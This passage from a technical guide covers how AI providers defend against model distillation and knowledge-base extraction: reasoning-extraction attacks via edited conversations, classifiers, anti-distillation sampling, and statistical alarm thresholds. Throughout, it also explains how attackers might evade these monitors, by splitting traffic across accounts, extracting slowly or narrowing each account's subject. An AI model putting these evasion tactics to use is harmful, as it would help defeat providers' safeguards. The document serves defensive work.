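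How much a student model learns from reasoning summaries depends on how capable it was before training. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on only the visible outputs and reasoning summaries that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna shows its customers. The student's score rose from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified and from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, which tests whether a model can complete everyday tasks in simulated apps.

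The method leaves the reasoning section of each training example empty and puts the summary after it. A second training objective keeps the student close to its original behaviour. When the student is later allowed to reason, it does so in its own style but acts more like the teacher. In a separate test with an open teacher, training on the teacher's actions alone raised the same student's AppWorld score from 7% to 18%, and adding summaries raised it to 35%. A provider that hides its model's reasoning but returns detailed summaries therefore still gives away useful training material.

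**Checks on returned reasoning.** Like OpenAI's service, Claude's API gives customers the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and their software sends it back to continue a conversation. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the earlier part of the conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before the reasoning are the same as when Claude produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, removes the reasoning and lets Claude answer without it.

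On several models, another check lets only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, use it. This makes it harder for distillers to move a collection of conversations to new accounts after a ban. It also protects honest customers, because reasoning can contain private information that they can't see in its encrypted form. Anthropic's technical guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, advises developers who delete a secret from a conversation to also delete all the reasoning that follows it.

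The check on earlier messages began with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse. Older accounts remain exempt on four models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so a distiller with old accounts may still be able to edit conversations on those models. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers all accounts.

Some honest developers have to change their software. Long-running agents often shorten the early part of a conversation to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools, any of which can fail the check. Anthropic offers replacements for the common cases. Removing the reasoning avoids the error, but Claude may then generate many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

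许 reports that Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to stop attempts to extract reasoning, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The classifier has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it between special tags. Anthropic had previously built a two-stage system to stop attempts to bypass Claude's safety rules. In that system, a classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first stage can flag harmless exchanges fairly often, because users see a refusal only if the second stage also flags the exchange.

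Suppose the distillation classifier works the same way, with a first stage that flags 5% of honest requests and a second that wrongly confirms 1% of those. The false positive rate is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. If the second stage costs ten times as much to run as the first, using both costs an average of 1.5 times the first stage's cost per honest request, instead of 10 times for the second stage alone. At the rate Anthropic gives, the classifier would still wrongly block up to 10,000 of every ten million honest requests. That rate also measures only the harm to honest users, so a classifier that never blocked anything would have a rate of 0%.

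**Costs and bans.** Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face stricter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false positive rate below 0.1%, so customers also pay for legitimate requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away this traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens.

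OpenAI describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement in its November post. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's system drops the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and scans the commands the model sends to outside tools for reasoning.

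The lower the success rate, the more a distiller pays per example. If each successful attempt yields one example, a distiller needs about two attempts per example at 54% and 500 at 0.2%. At the lower rate, collecting 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used to train its student models, would take about 400 million attempts. Charging for blocked requests makes this even less attractive, and so much failed traffic would be easy to notice. Someone who wants a single piece of reasoning can still afford 500 attempts.

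O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents, because it often contains the first sign that a process has gone wrong. Withholding it hurts customers, especially companies that let agents change files or send payments. Summaries preserve some of the benefit but may leave out the step where the mistake happened.

### What the estimate of 90 to 99% covers

Anthropic bases its estimate on "early evidence". Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. This is the same range in another form, so the estimate is about reasoning. A distiller who gets no reasoning may still collect code, grades and final answers, which the CoT-Proxy results suggest remain valuable.

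A provider can also count only the distillation it detects. If some distillers switched to methods that Anthropic doesn't detect, the measured amount would fall further than the true amount. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in telling customers and rivals that its defences work. But it discloses the lost revenue and the inconvenience to honest developers, and the checks on edited conversations close a route that distillers are known to have used. A large drop in extracted reasoning is plausible, but the exact range is uncertain.

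Distillers can also switch to another company's model. Anthropic warns that its own defences could be wasted if other developers and platforms do not build similar ones, and points out that those companies have little incentive to, because distillers are paying customers.

### Altering the answers

A distiller whose account is blocked knows to switch to another. NSA, CISA and FBI therefore suggest that providers respond less visibly, by subtly altering their answers to suspected distillers so that the collected data is less useful. A provider could leave out useful steps, answer with a weaker model or introduce errors. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) also reviews earlier methods that steer a model towards words that make a student model learn badly.

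Giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers can seriously harm a customer whom the provider suspects by mistake. A blocked customer can complain or use another service, but one who receives these answers may put faulty code into a product or rely on a wrong calculation. Honest accounts greatly outnumber distillers, so even if the detector has a low false positive rate, many of the altered answers could go to honest people, including programmers who share a proxy network with distillers.

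The benefit is doubtful too. The advisory itself says the accused companies test answers for signs of tampering. They can also filter their data in the usual way, for example by running the code and discarding whatever fails. Filtering would remove obvious errors, and the errors subtle enough to survive are the most dangerous for an honest customer. Answering openly with a weaker model is safer, because customers can judge whether the answer is good enough for their purpose.

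Diao and colleagues propose Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS) to make extracted data less useful without giving any single account worse answers. A model chooses words partly at random, using a stream of numbers generated from a value called a seed. Normally every request gets a new seed. LADS instead groups queries by meaning and derives the seed from the group, a secret key and the number of queries the account has sent in that group.

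Someone using a single account notices no difference, because each answer is as likely to appear as before, and repeated questions get independent answers because the count goes up each time. But when a distiller sends similar questions through many accounts, the first questions from all the accounts share one seed, the second questions share another, and so on. The answers are therefore less varied than usual, and the student model learns less from them.

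The effect is clearest for a generator that takes no prompt. A distiller who requests 200 images from each of 50 accounts would normally receive 10,000 different images. With LADS, every account receives the same 200. Under standard assumptions, the upper limit on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent examples, so LADS makes that limit about seven times (√50) larger. With prompts, how much the distiller loses depends on how many groups its questions cover, because the same seed produces different answers to different questions.

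Diao and colleagues tested LADS on image generation, mathematics and programming, and found that students learned less in all three. For the language tests, the teacher was a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, and the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

A provider can use LADS without accusing any customer, which is its main advantage over altered answers. But a distiller could probably weaken it by giving each account its own subject, without reducing the number of requests each account sends. If only one account asks about geometry and only one about databases, few of their questions fall into the same group, so the seeds rarely repeat. The distiller would have to guess the boundaries between groups, and accounts devoted to one narrow subject might be easier to notice.

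Large honest customers could also get less varied responses. If a company gives every employee a separate account and 50 employees ask for ideas for the same advertising campaign, LADS would make their suggestions more alike. A provider could avoid this by counting all the company's accounts as one, but then a distiller would have a reason to register its accounts as a single company. That company would still have to pass the provider's identity checks, and its combined traffic would fill a detection window much sooner.

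## Setting thresholds against normal usage

The detectors described so far all produce a number, such as an account's new chunks this week or the discrepancy between two batches of queries. The defender must decide how high that number can go before it triggers a response. No single limit suits every platform, because 500 new chunks a week may be far too high for a help desk and too low for a team of auditors. A defender can choose, in this order, what to measure, whose activity to add together, the time window, the comparison group, the threshold and the action.

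### What to count, for whom and for how long

A good measure counts something the attacker must have, such as new chunks for someone copying a knowledge base. The table gives a starting point for each asset.

| Asset | Measure | Whose activity to add up | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding store | Embeddings returned; distinct records received | Each credential | An hour; the credential's lifetime |
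| Knowledge base | New chunks received | Each account, organisation and linked group | A day, a week and a year |
| Training data | Near-identical prompts; words matching protected text | All accounts together for prompts; each account for matching text | A day and a month |
| Model behaviour | Discrepancy from normal queries; requests built from one template | Each linked group | 1,500 queries; a month |

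A single account is the easiest unit to act on, but an attacker can replace it in minutes. A customer organisation is harder to replace, but its total combines one attacker's usage with that of hundreds of legitimate users. Grouping linked accounts can reveal an attack split across them, but only if the links are correct. Liu and colleagues' discrepancy test can be applied to a window drawn from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service, as can simpler counts. A defender can therefore run either method at several levels at once.

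A defender needs several time windows to catch both fast and slow copying, but each added window can flag more legitimate users by mistake. If an account has daily, weekly and yearly limits, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate could be as high as 0.3%.

### Why the mean plus three standard deviations fails

A popular rule raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If legitimate usage followed a normal distribution, the rule would flag only about one legitimate value in 740, but usage of AI services doesn't come close to following one.

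*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed requests to Alibaba's cloud service. For one of the company's smaller language models, 29 of the 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Suppose all the clients together sent a million requests a day, split equally within each group. Each of the 29 large clients would send about 31,000 and each of the others about 42. The mean would be 415 and the standard deviation about 3,400, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would go off at roughly 10,500 requests. All 29 large clients would trigger it every day, while an ordinary client could send about 250 times its usual number without triggering it.

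The same service's traffic to a reasoning model was less concentrated, with ten of 25,913 clients sending half of the requests. The same calculation still flags all ten, and an ordinary client's traffic could grow about 155-fold before being flagged.

Spending is just as uneven. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1% of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July, more than 600 times as much as the typical company. The top 10% spent about $650. Dina's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (2026) gives similar figures from the payments company Ramp, including a median of $11.38 per employee per month.

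Extreme values also raise the standard deviation, which makes them harder to detect. In a group of ten accounts, no account can be more than three standard deviations above the group's mean, even if it copies the whole knowledge base while the other nine do nothing. A defender who applies a three-standard-deviation rule to small teams could therefore have an alarm that never goes off.

### Percentiles within a peer group

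A percentile avoids this problem because it depends on the order of the values, not their size. To find the 99th percentile for 2,000 support workers, the monitor sorts their weekly counts of new chunks and takes the 1,980th from the bottom. If that count is 140, the percentile is 140 whether the busiest worker received 300 chunks or 15,000.

The percentile also fixes the number of alarms. Twenty of the 2,000 workers will be above the 99th percentile every week, even if all 2,000 are honest. If reviewers have time for only five cases a week from this group, the threshold has to be at the 99.75th percentile. Being above the threshold means that a worker's usage is unusual, which is not by itself evidence of theft.

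How much usage varies depends on who is in the group. Colleagues doing similar work often differ moderately. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), the busiest fifth of a health-record assistant's users carried out 59% of the tasks, nearly six times as many per person as the rest. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that workers at the 95th percentile send six times as many messages as the median employee. Usage varies far more among Alibaba's clients, because one client may be a student and another a chatbot with a million users.

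Giving staff agents can widen the gap further. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* reports that some Microsoft employees spent between $10,000 and $28,000 a month on tokens, against a median of $300. That median covers only a tiny share of the workforce, so the true spread is unclear, but one legitimate employee can evidently spend about 90 times as much as another.

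People and software therefore belong in separate groups. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a service that runs mostly open models. About half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one, too fast for someone typing. Most users sent relatively few requests, and the busiest may have been automated applications, proxies or programs that route requests between models.

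Groups should be based on facts that an attacker can't easily choose, such as a verified job, the type of contract or the product in use. If users can get the auditors' limits just by saying they are auditors, attackers will say so too. Groups also need enough members. Forty accounts are too few to locate the 99.9th percentile, so the defender has to add more weeks of data, merge similar groups or estimate the upper end of the distribution mathematically.

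### Extreme-value thresholds

Engineers who design sea defences have the same difficulty, because they must estimate the height of waves larger than any yet measured. After a storm flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, statisticians developed methods for estimating such heights from the largest waves on record. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) adapts one of these methods to set alarm thresholds automatically.

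The method relies on a theorem about the upper end, or tail, of a distribution. For most distributions, the amounts by which large values exceed a high starting level follow roughly the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. The defender fits this curve to the largest values and extends it to the rarity they want. The threshold is

z = t + (s/g)((qn/m)^(−g) − 1)

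where

- z is the alarm threshold;
- t is the starting level, which Siffer and colleagues put at the 98th percentile;
- n is the number of past values, and m is the number of them above t;
- q is the chance that a normal value exceeds z, which the defender chooses;
- s is the scale, which describes how far values typically go beyond t;
- g is the shape, which describes how slowly the tail thins out.

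Software finds the s and g that make the observed excesses most probable. If g is negative, the tail has an upper limit. If g is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and the formula becomes z = t + s ln(m/(qn)). If g is positive, very large values are more common than under an exponential tail.

Suppose 50 weeks of records for a peer group of 200 people give 10,000 weekly counts of new chunks. The 98th percentile is 120, so 200 counts lie above it. The fit gives s = 40 and g = 0.25, and the defender wants an alarm on one in 10,000 normal weekly counts, so q = 0.0001. Then qn/m is 0.005, and 0.005 to the power −0.25 is 3.76. The threshold is 120 + 160 × 2.76, or about 562 new chunks. With 200 people, that would produce one false alarm roughly every 50 weeks. Without the fit, the threshold would depend on the single largest of the 10,000 counts.

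The threshold is sensitive to g. With the other values unchanged, it would be 332 if g were 0 and 1,171 if g were 0.5. The standard error of g is about (1 + g)/√m, which is 0.09 with 200 excesses. Siffer and colleagues typically start with about 1,000 values, which leaves 20 above the 98th percentile and a standard error of 0.28. That is enough data to start an alarm that improves as more arrives, but too little for a defender to base a ban on.

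In a test on network traffic, their software looked for bursts of connection requests. It calibrated itself on the last 1,000 measurements of one day, then ran on the next day's traffic. With q at one in 10,000, it detected 86% of the attack traffic with a false positive rate below 4%. That rate is far above q partly because the software flagged whole 50-millisecond windows, and the researchers counted every connection inside them. Values of q between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 all gave good results, so the choice need not be exact.

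The formula also assumes that the values are independent and come from one stable distribution with a single peak. Weekly counts from the same person are not independent, and a group that mixes people with scripts has two peaks. The defender should therefore check the predicted number of alarms against a few months of records not used in the fit.

### How rare extraction affects precision

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when extraction is rare. Suppose ten of a platform's 100,000 accounts are extracting data. A detector with a 90% detection rate catches nine of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 100 of the 99,990 honest accounts. Only nine of the roughly 109 alarms are real, so precision is about 8%.

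Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer break-ins. His hypothetical office produced a million log records a day, of which 20 came from two intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion but had a false positive rate of one in 1,000 would have a precision of about 2%. Reaching 66% would require a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because it can at most turn nine real alarms into ten, while there are hundreds of false alarms.

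Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms. He concluded from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships that most operators would completely lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

A false alarm rate is only meaningful if its period is stated. If the 0.1% rate applies to a daily test, the platform gets about 100 false alarms a day, or 3,000 a month, while the number of extracting accounts may stay at ten.

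Using odds makes it easier to add evidence. Before any alarm, the odds that an account is extracting are about 1 to 10,000. An alarm is 900 times as likely for an extracting account as for an honest one (90% against 0.1%), so it raises the odds to 0.09 to 1, which is the 8% above. If a second check flags 90% of extracting accounts and 5% of honest ones, a flag from it multiplies the odds by another 18, to 1.62 to 1, or a probability of 62%.

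The multiplication is valid only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. The table shows how much depends on this.

| Rule | Real cases flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Alarm and an independent second check | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Alarm and a second check that wrongly confirms half of the false alarms | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Alarms in two of four weeks, with independent errors | 10 | 0.6 | 94% |
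| Alarms in two of four weeks, with 50 honest accounts flagged every week | 10 | 50 | 17% |

Query counts are a poor second check on counts of new chunks, because busy people score highly on both. Payment links, planted markers and decoy documents are better checks because they have little to do with how busy someone is.

Waiting for a longer record before raising an alarm removes few of the false alarms that auditors cause, because an auditor who reads widely in one week will probably do so in the next. Once a reviewer has cleared such an account, the defender can move it to a more suitable peer group so that it stops causing false alarms in the following weeks. A rule based on a longer record also takes at least two weeks to act, and it doesn't help against an attacker who stays just below the weekly limit throughout.

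### Slow and divided extraction

An attacker who wants 5,000 chunks at 100 new chunks a day needs 50 days with one account, or one day with 50 accounts. If the knowledge base has 20,000 chunks and each query returns five at random, the coverage formula gives about 1,150 queries in total, or an average of 23 a day for the single account. An interested employee might well send that many.

A cumulative limit, such as the coverage limit in exposure accounting, catches a single account however slowly it extracts data. If the limit covers a year, it has to be high enough to allow a year of honest use of the assistant, so it is slow to catch an account that suddenly speeds up.

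The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, reacts sooner. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for spotting small, lasting changes in factory output. For each account, the monitor keeps one running score S and updates it every day:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − k)

Here x is the day's number of new chunks and k is an allowance. Counts above k raise the score S, and counts below k lower it, but never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

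Suppose the accounts in a peer group normally receive 20 new chunks a day and the defender wants to catch anyone who receives 60. A sensible allowance, k, is halfway between, at 40. The defender sets the alarm limit, h, to 400. An account receiving 100 chunks a day adds 60 to its score each day and triggers an alarm on the seventh day, after 700 chunks. At 60 a day, the alarm comes on the 21st day, after 1,260 chunks. An employee who receives 250 chunks on one busy day reaches a score of 210, which 11 normal days bring back to zero. The defender can choose h by running the test on past records of honest use and raising it until the number of alarms is acceptable.

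CUSUM also guarantees a maximum that an account can extract without triggering the alarm. However an attacker spreads the requests over T days, the score at the end is at least the total number of new chunks minus kT, so an account that never triggers the alarm can receive at most h + kT new chunks in any period of T days. Here that is 1,600 in 30 days, and the 5,000 chunks would take at least 115 days instead of 50. Over a full year the maximum is 15,000 chunks, three quarters of the collection, so CUSUM also needs a yearly limit.

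Neither test flags 50 accounts that each take 100 chunks on one day and then stop. Their scores reach only 60. To catch them, the monitor has to apply the same tests to the combined counts of linked accounts. Fifty times the limit for one account would be far too high for the group, because honest colleagues tend to read the same documents. The defender can instead draw many random sets of 50 honest accounts, count the different chunks each set received, and use a high percentile of those counts as the limit. Real teams share more interests than random sets do, so they should usually fall well below that limit.

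Usage records can help identify which accounts to group. Nixon and colleagues found that one popular model had little activity at the start of the month, then many users became active within the same short period. They suggest that related accounts may have been splitting traffic to stay within the platform's limits, though a coordinated application would look similar.

Extraction is hardest to detect when it is both slow and split across accounts. Fifty accounts that each take two new chunks a day also collect 5,000 in 50 days, and each is less active than the average employee in the example. If the defender can't link the accounts, the only remaining signal is in the platform's total. A full copy has to include chunks that almost nobody reads, so a daily count of chunks that no account had received in the previous 90 days might rise. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the launch of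 a new department could also raise the count.

### From probability to action

Whether an alarm justifies an action depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the account is extracting data, F the cost of acting against an honest account, and M the loss that the action would prevent if the account is extracting. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. The defender should act when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means when

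p > F/(F + M)

Logging an honest customer's activity for longer costs very little, while banning them may lose their business. Each action therefore has its own threshold. The costs in this table are invented, but their order should be the same on most platforms.

| Action | Cost if the account is honest (F) | Loss prevented if it is extracting (M) | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a detailed log for longer | $2 | $2,000 | 0.1% |
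| Slow the delivery of new chunks | $50 | $5,000 | 1% |
| Ask for proof of identity | $500 | $10,000 | 5% |
| Ban the account | $30,000 | $20,000 | 60% |

At a precision of 8%, the first three actions are worthwhile but a ban is not. After the independent second check, the probability that the account is extracting is 62%, which only just justifies a ban. Precision is an average over all alarms, and an account barely above the threshold is less likely to be extracting than one at ten times the threshold. The most severe actions should therefore depend on each account's score and the other evidence about it.

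Slowing retrieval works best if it applies only to chunks the account has not received before. A limit of 20 new chunks a day would stretch the theft of 5,000 chunks to 250 days, while a help-desk worker could still consult familiar documents at full speed. Someone starting a project on an unfamiliar subject would be slowed by the limit, so the assistant should tell them about it and offer a quick way to get it lifted.

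An operator who doesn't respond to a signal today can still respond tomorrow. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes rules based on waiting times. During a week's delay, an account taking 100 chunks a day gets 700, but one taking 5,000 a day gets the whole collection. Fast extraction therefore justifies slowing the account automatically within minutes, while slow extraction leaves time for a person to review the activity first.

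M is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. A price list may be worth millions to a competitor today and nothing a year later. Owners who can't put a figure on a document can run the calculation with a low and a high estimate, and they don't need a more exact value if both lead to the same action.

### New accounts, bulk users and changing habits

A new account has no history, and nearly every chunk it receives is new. Comparing it with established colleagues would flag most new employees, so the comparison should be with other accounts in the same week of their existence. As records build up, the monitor can blend the two sources:

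expected use = (a × group average + d × own average)/(a + d)

where d is the number of days of history and a is the number of days after which the account's own record counts as much as the group's. With a = 30, a group average of 20 new chunks a day and ten days of history averaging 60, the expected use is 30. Four fifths of any sudden enthusiasm would be gone if the account had only a week or so behind it, which makes the blend slow to excuse a newcomer who starts at full speed. That is useful, since NSA, CISA and FBI list immediate maximum use by a new account among the signs of distillation.

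A detector should never compare an account only with its own average. Axelsson warned that attackers could train a detector to classify their activity as normal. An account that starts at 20 new chunks a day and grows by 5% a week will reach about 250 a day after a year without any abrupt change. A ceiling based on the peer group's usage stops this gradual increase.

It is best to register legitimate bulk users before they trigger an alarm. An auditor, a team testing the assistant or the owner of a migration job can list the documents needed, the expected volume and an end date, and use a separate credential. The monitor then compares the activity with the registration. If an audit of Brazilian contracts starts fetching engineering drawings, someone should ask why, even if the volume is within the agreed limit.

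Large customers of a model need individual baselines. Xiang and colleagues found that the biggest clients' request rates fluctuated considerably over 48 hours, while the typical length of their requests and answers was often stable. A lasting change in what a large client sends may therefore be more informative than a temporary rise in its request volume. If the client is a reseller, the provider can require it to attach a pseudonymous identifier for each of its own customers, because otherwise a distiller's requests could go unnoticed within the reseller's large, normal-looking total.

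Normal use is also changing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while staff in legal roles generated 13 times as many. If the researchers' growth was steady, it was about 75% a month, and the median would have passed a limit set at ten times its starting level in just over four months. OpenAI's researchers are hardly typical, but the gap between heavy and typical use is widening elsewhere too. OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals* reports that leading firms use 3.5 times as much AI per worker as typical firms, up from twice as much in April 2025, and that the number of messages explains only 36% of the gap.

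Measures of usage don't necessarily rise together. On the service that Nixon and colleagues studied, daily requests rose through mid-2025 and then declined into 2026. The median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, while newer users tended to send longer prompts. A threshold on answer length set in the first month would have been badly out of date by the last month.

Siffer and colleagues adapt their method to drifting data by subtracting a moving average of recent normal values and setting the threshold on what remains. In one of their tests, the upper limit stayed too high after the pattern changed because the software kept every earlier peak, so they suggest keeping only the most recent ones. A moving baseline can also come to include an attack's activity, so it doesn't replace a trusted set of records.

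Limits on the total taken should not rise with usage. If every employee starts using agents and the median number of new chunks triples, a copy of 5,000 chunks is worth as much to a thief as before. The owner may have to accept more alarms or give the agents access to fewer documents.

### Replaying test attacks

Past records show how often a threshold disturbs honest users, but rarely how often it catches extraction, because most owners have no confirmed cases. Owners can create test cases without attacking the live system by having an authorized tester run published extraction methods against a copy of the assistant and save the log of chunks received. The defender then adds this log to a copy of the real records, as if one account or fifty had received the chunks at various speeds, and runs the detector on the result.

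The most useful result is the number of chunks the attacker would have extracted before the alarm. A 100% detection rate is of little use if, on average, the alarm comes after the attacker has taken 15,000 of 20,000 chunks. The replays should include attacks that use natural questions and attacks by someone who knows the limits, since almost any threshold would catch an attack that sends 1,000 copying requests in an hour.

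A detector that catches all of 30 independent test attacks could still have a true detection rate as low as about 90%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that its false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent cases of normal use with no false alarms. Thirty replays of the same attack at slightly different times are much weaker evidence than 30 different attacks. The defender should repeat the tests whenever the documents, the embedding model or the number of chunks per answer changes, and keep the test records out of the baseline.

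### What the defender may log

A record of what each person received is sensitive because, in a hospital or a personnel department, the list of documents someone consulted can reveal an illness or a complaint. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) accepts network security as a legitimate reason for processing personal data, but an organisation may collect only what it needs and must delete it when the need ends. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the regulation still applies if someone can reverse the codes. It also restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect people, which is another reason to have a person review bans. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs its agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff.

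Deletion rules can cause a detector to miss slow extraction. If the owner deletes logs after 30 days, someone taking 100 new chunks a day never appears to have more than 3,000. Running totals such as CUSUM solve part of the problem, since CUSUM needs only one number per account and that number contains no information about the documents. However, to tell whether a chunk is new, the monitor has to keep a record of which ones the account already has.

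A compact summary called HyperLogLog can estimate the number of different chunks without keeping a readable list. About 1.5 kilobytes per account gives a typical error of roughly 2%, and the monitor can merge the summaries of several accounts to estimate their joint total. At 5,000 chunks, a 2% error is 100 chunks, as much as the slow attacker takes in a day, so the method suits yearly limits better than daily ones. It also gives only partial secrecy, because someone with the summary can still rule out some chunks.

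A contract may forbid a model provider to keep a customer's prompts and answers. Storing embeddings of the prompts instead would break that promise, because embedding inversion can recover much of the text. If the contract allows statistics about the queries to be kept, the provider can compute a discrepancy score in memory, keep the score and discard the queries. The provider may also still have request times, token counts and account identifiers. Nixon and colleagues analysed records that contained no prompts and could still see accounts becoming active together.

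Without the text, a reviewer can't check whether a suspicious customer was distilling the model or running a busy translation service. The provider could ask customers who want no retention to prove their identity, register their expected volume and agree to a short period of logging if their use far exceeds that volume. A customer with confidential data might reasonably refuse the logging. The provider would then have to rely on volume limits and accept that it will miss more extraction.
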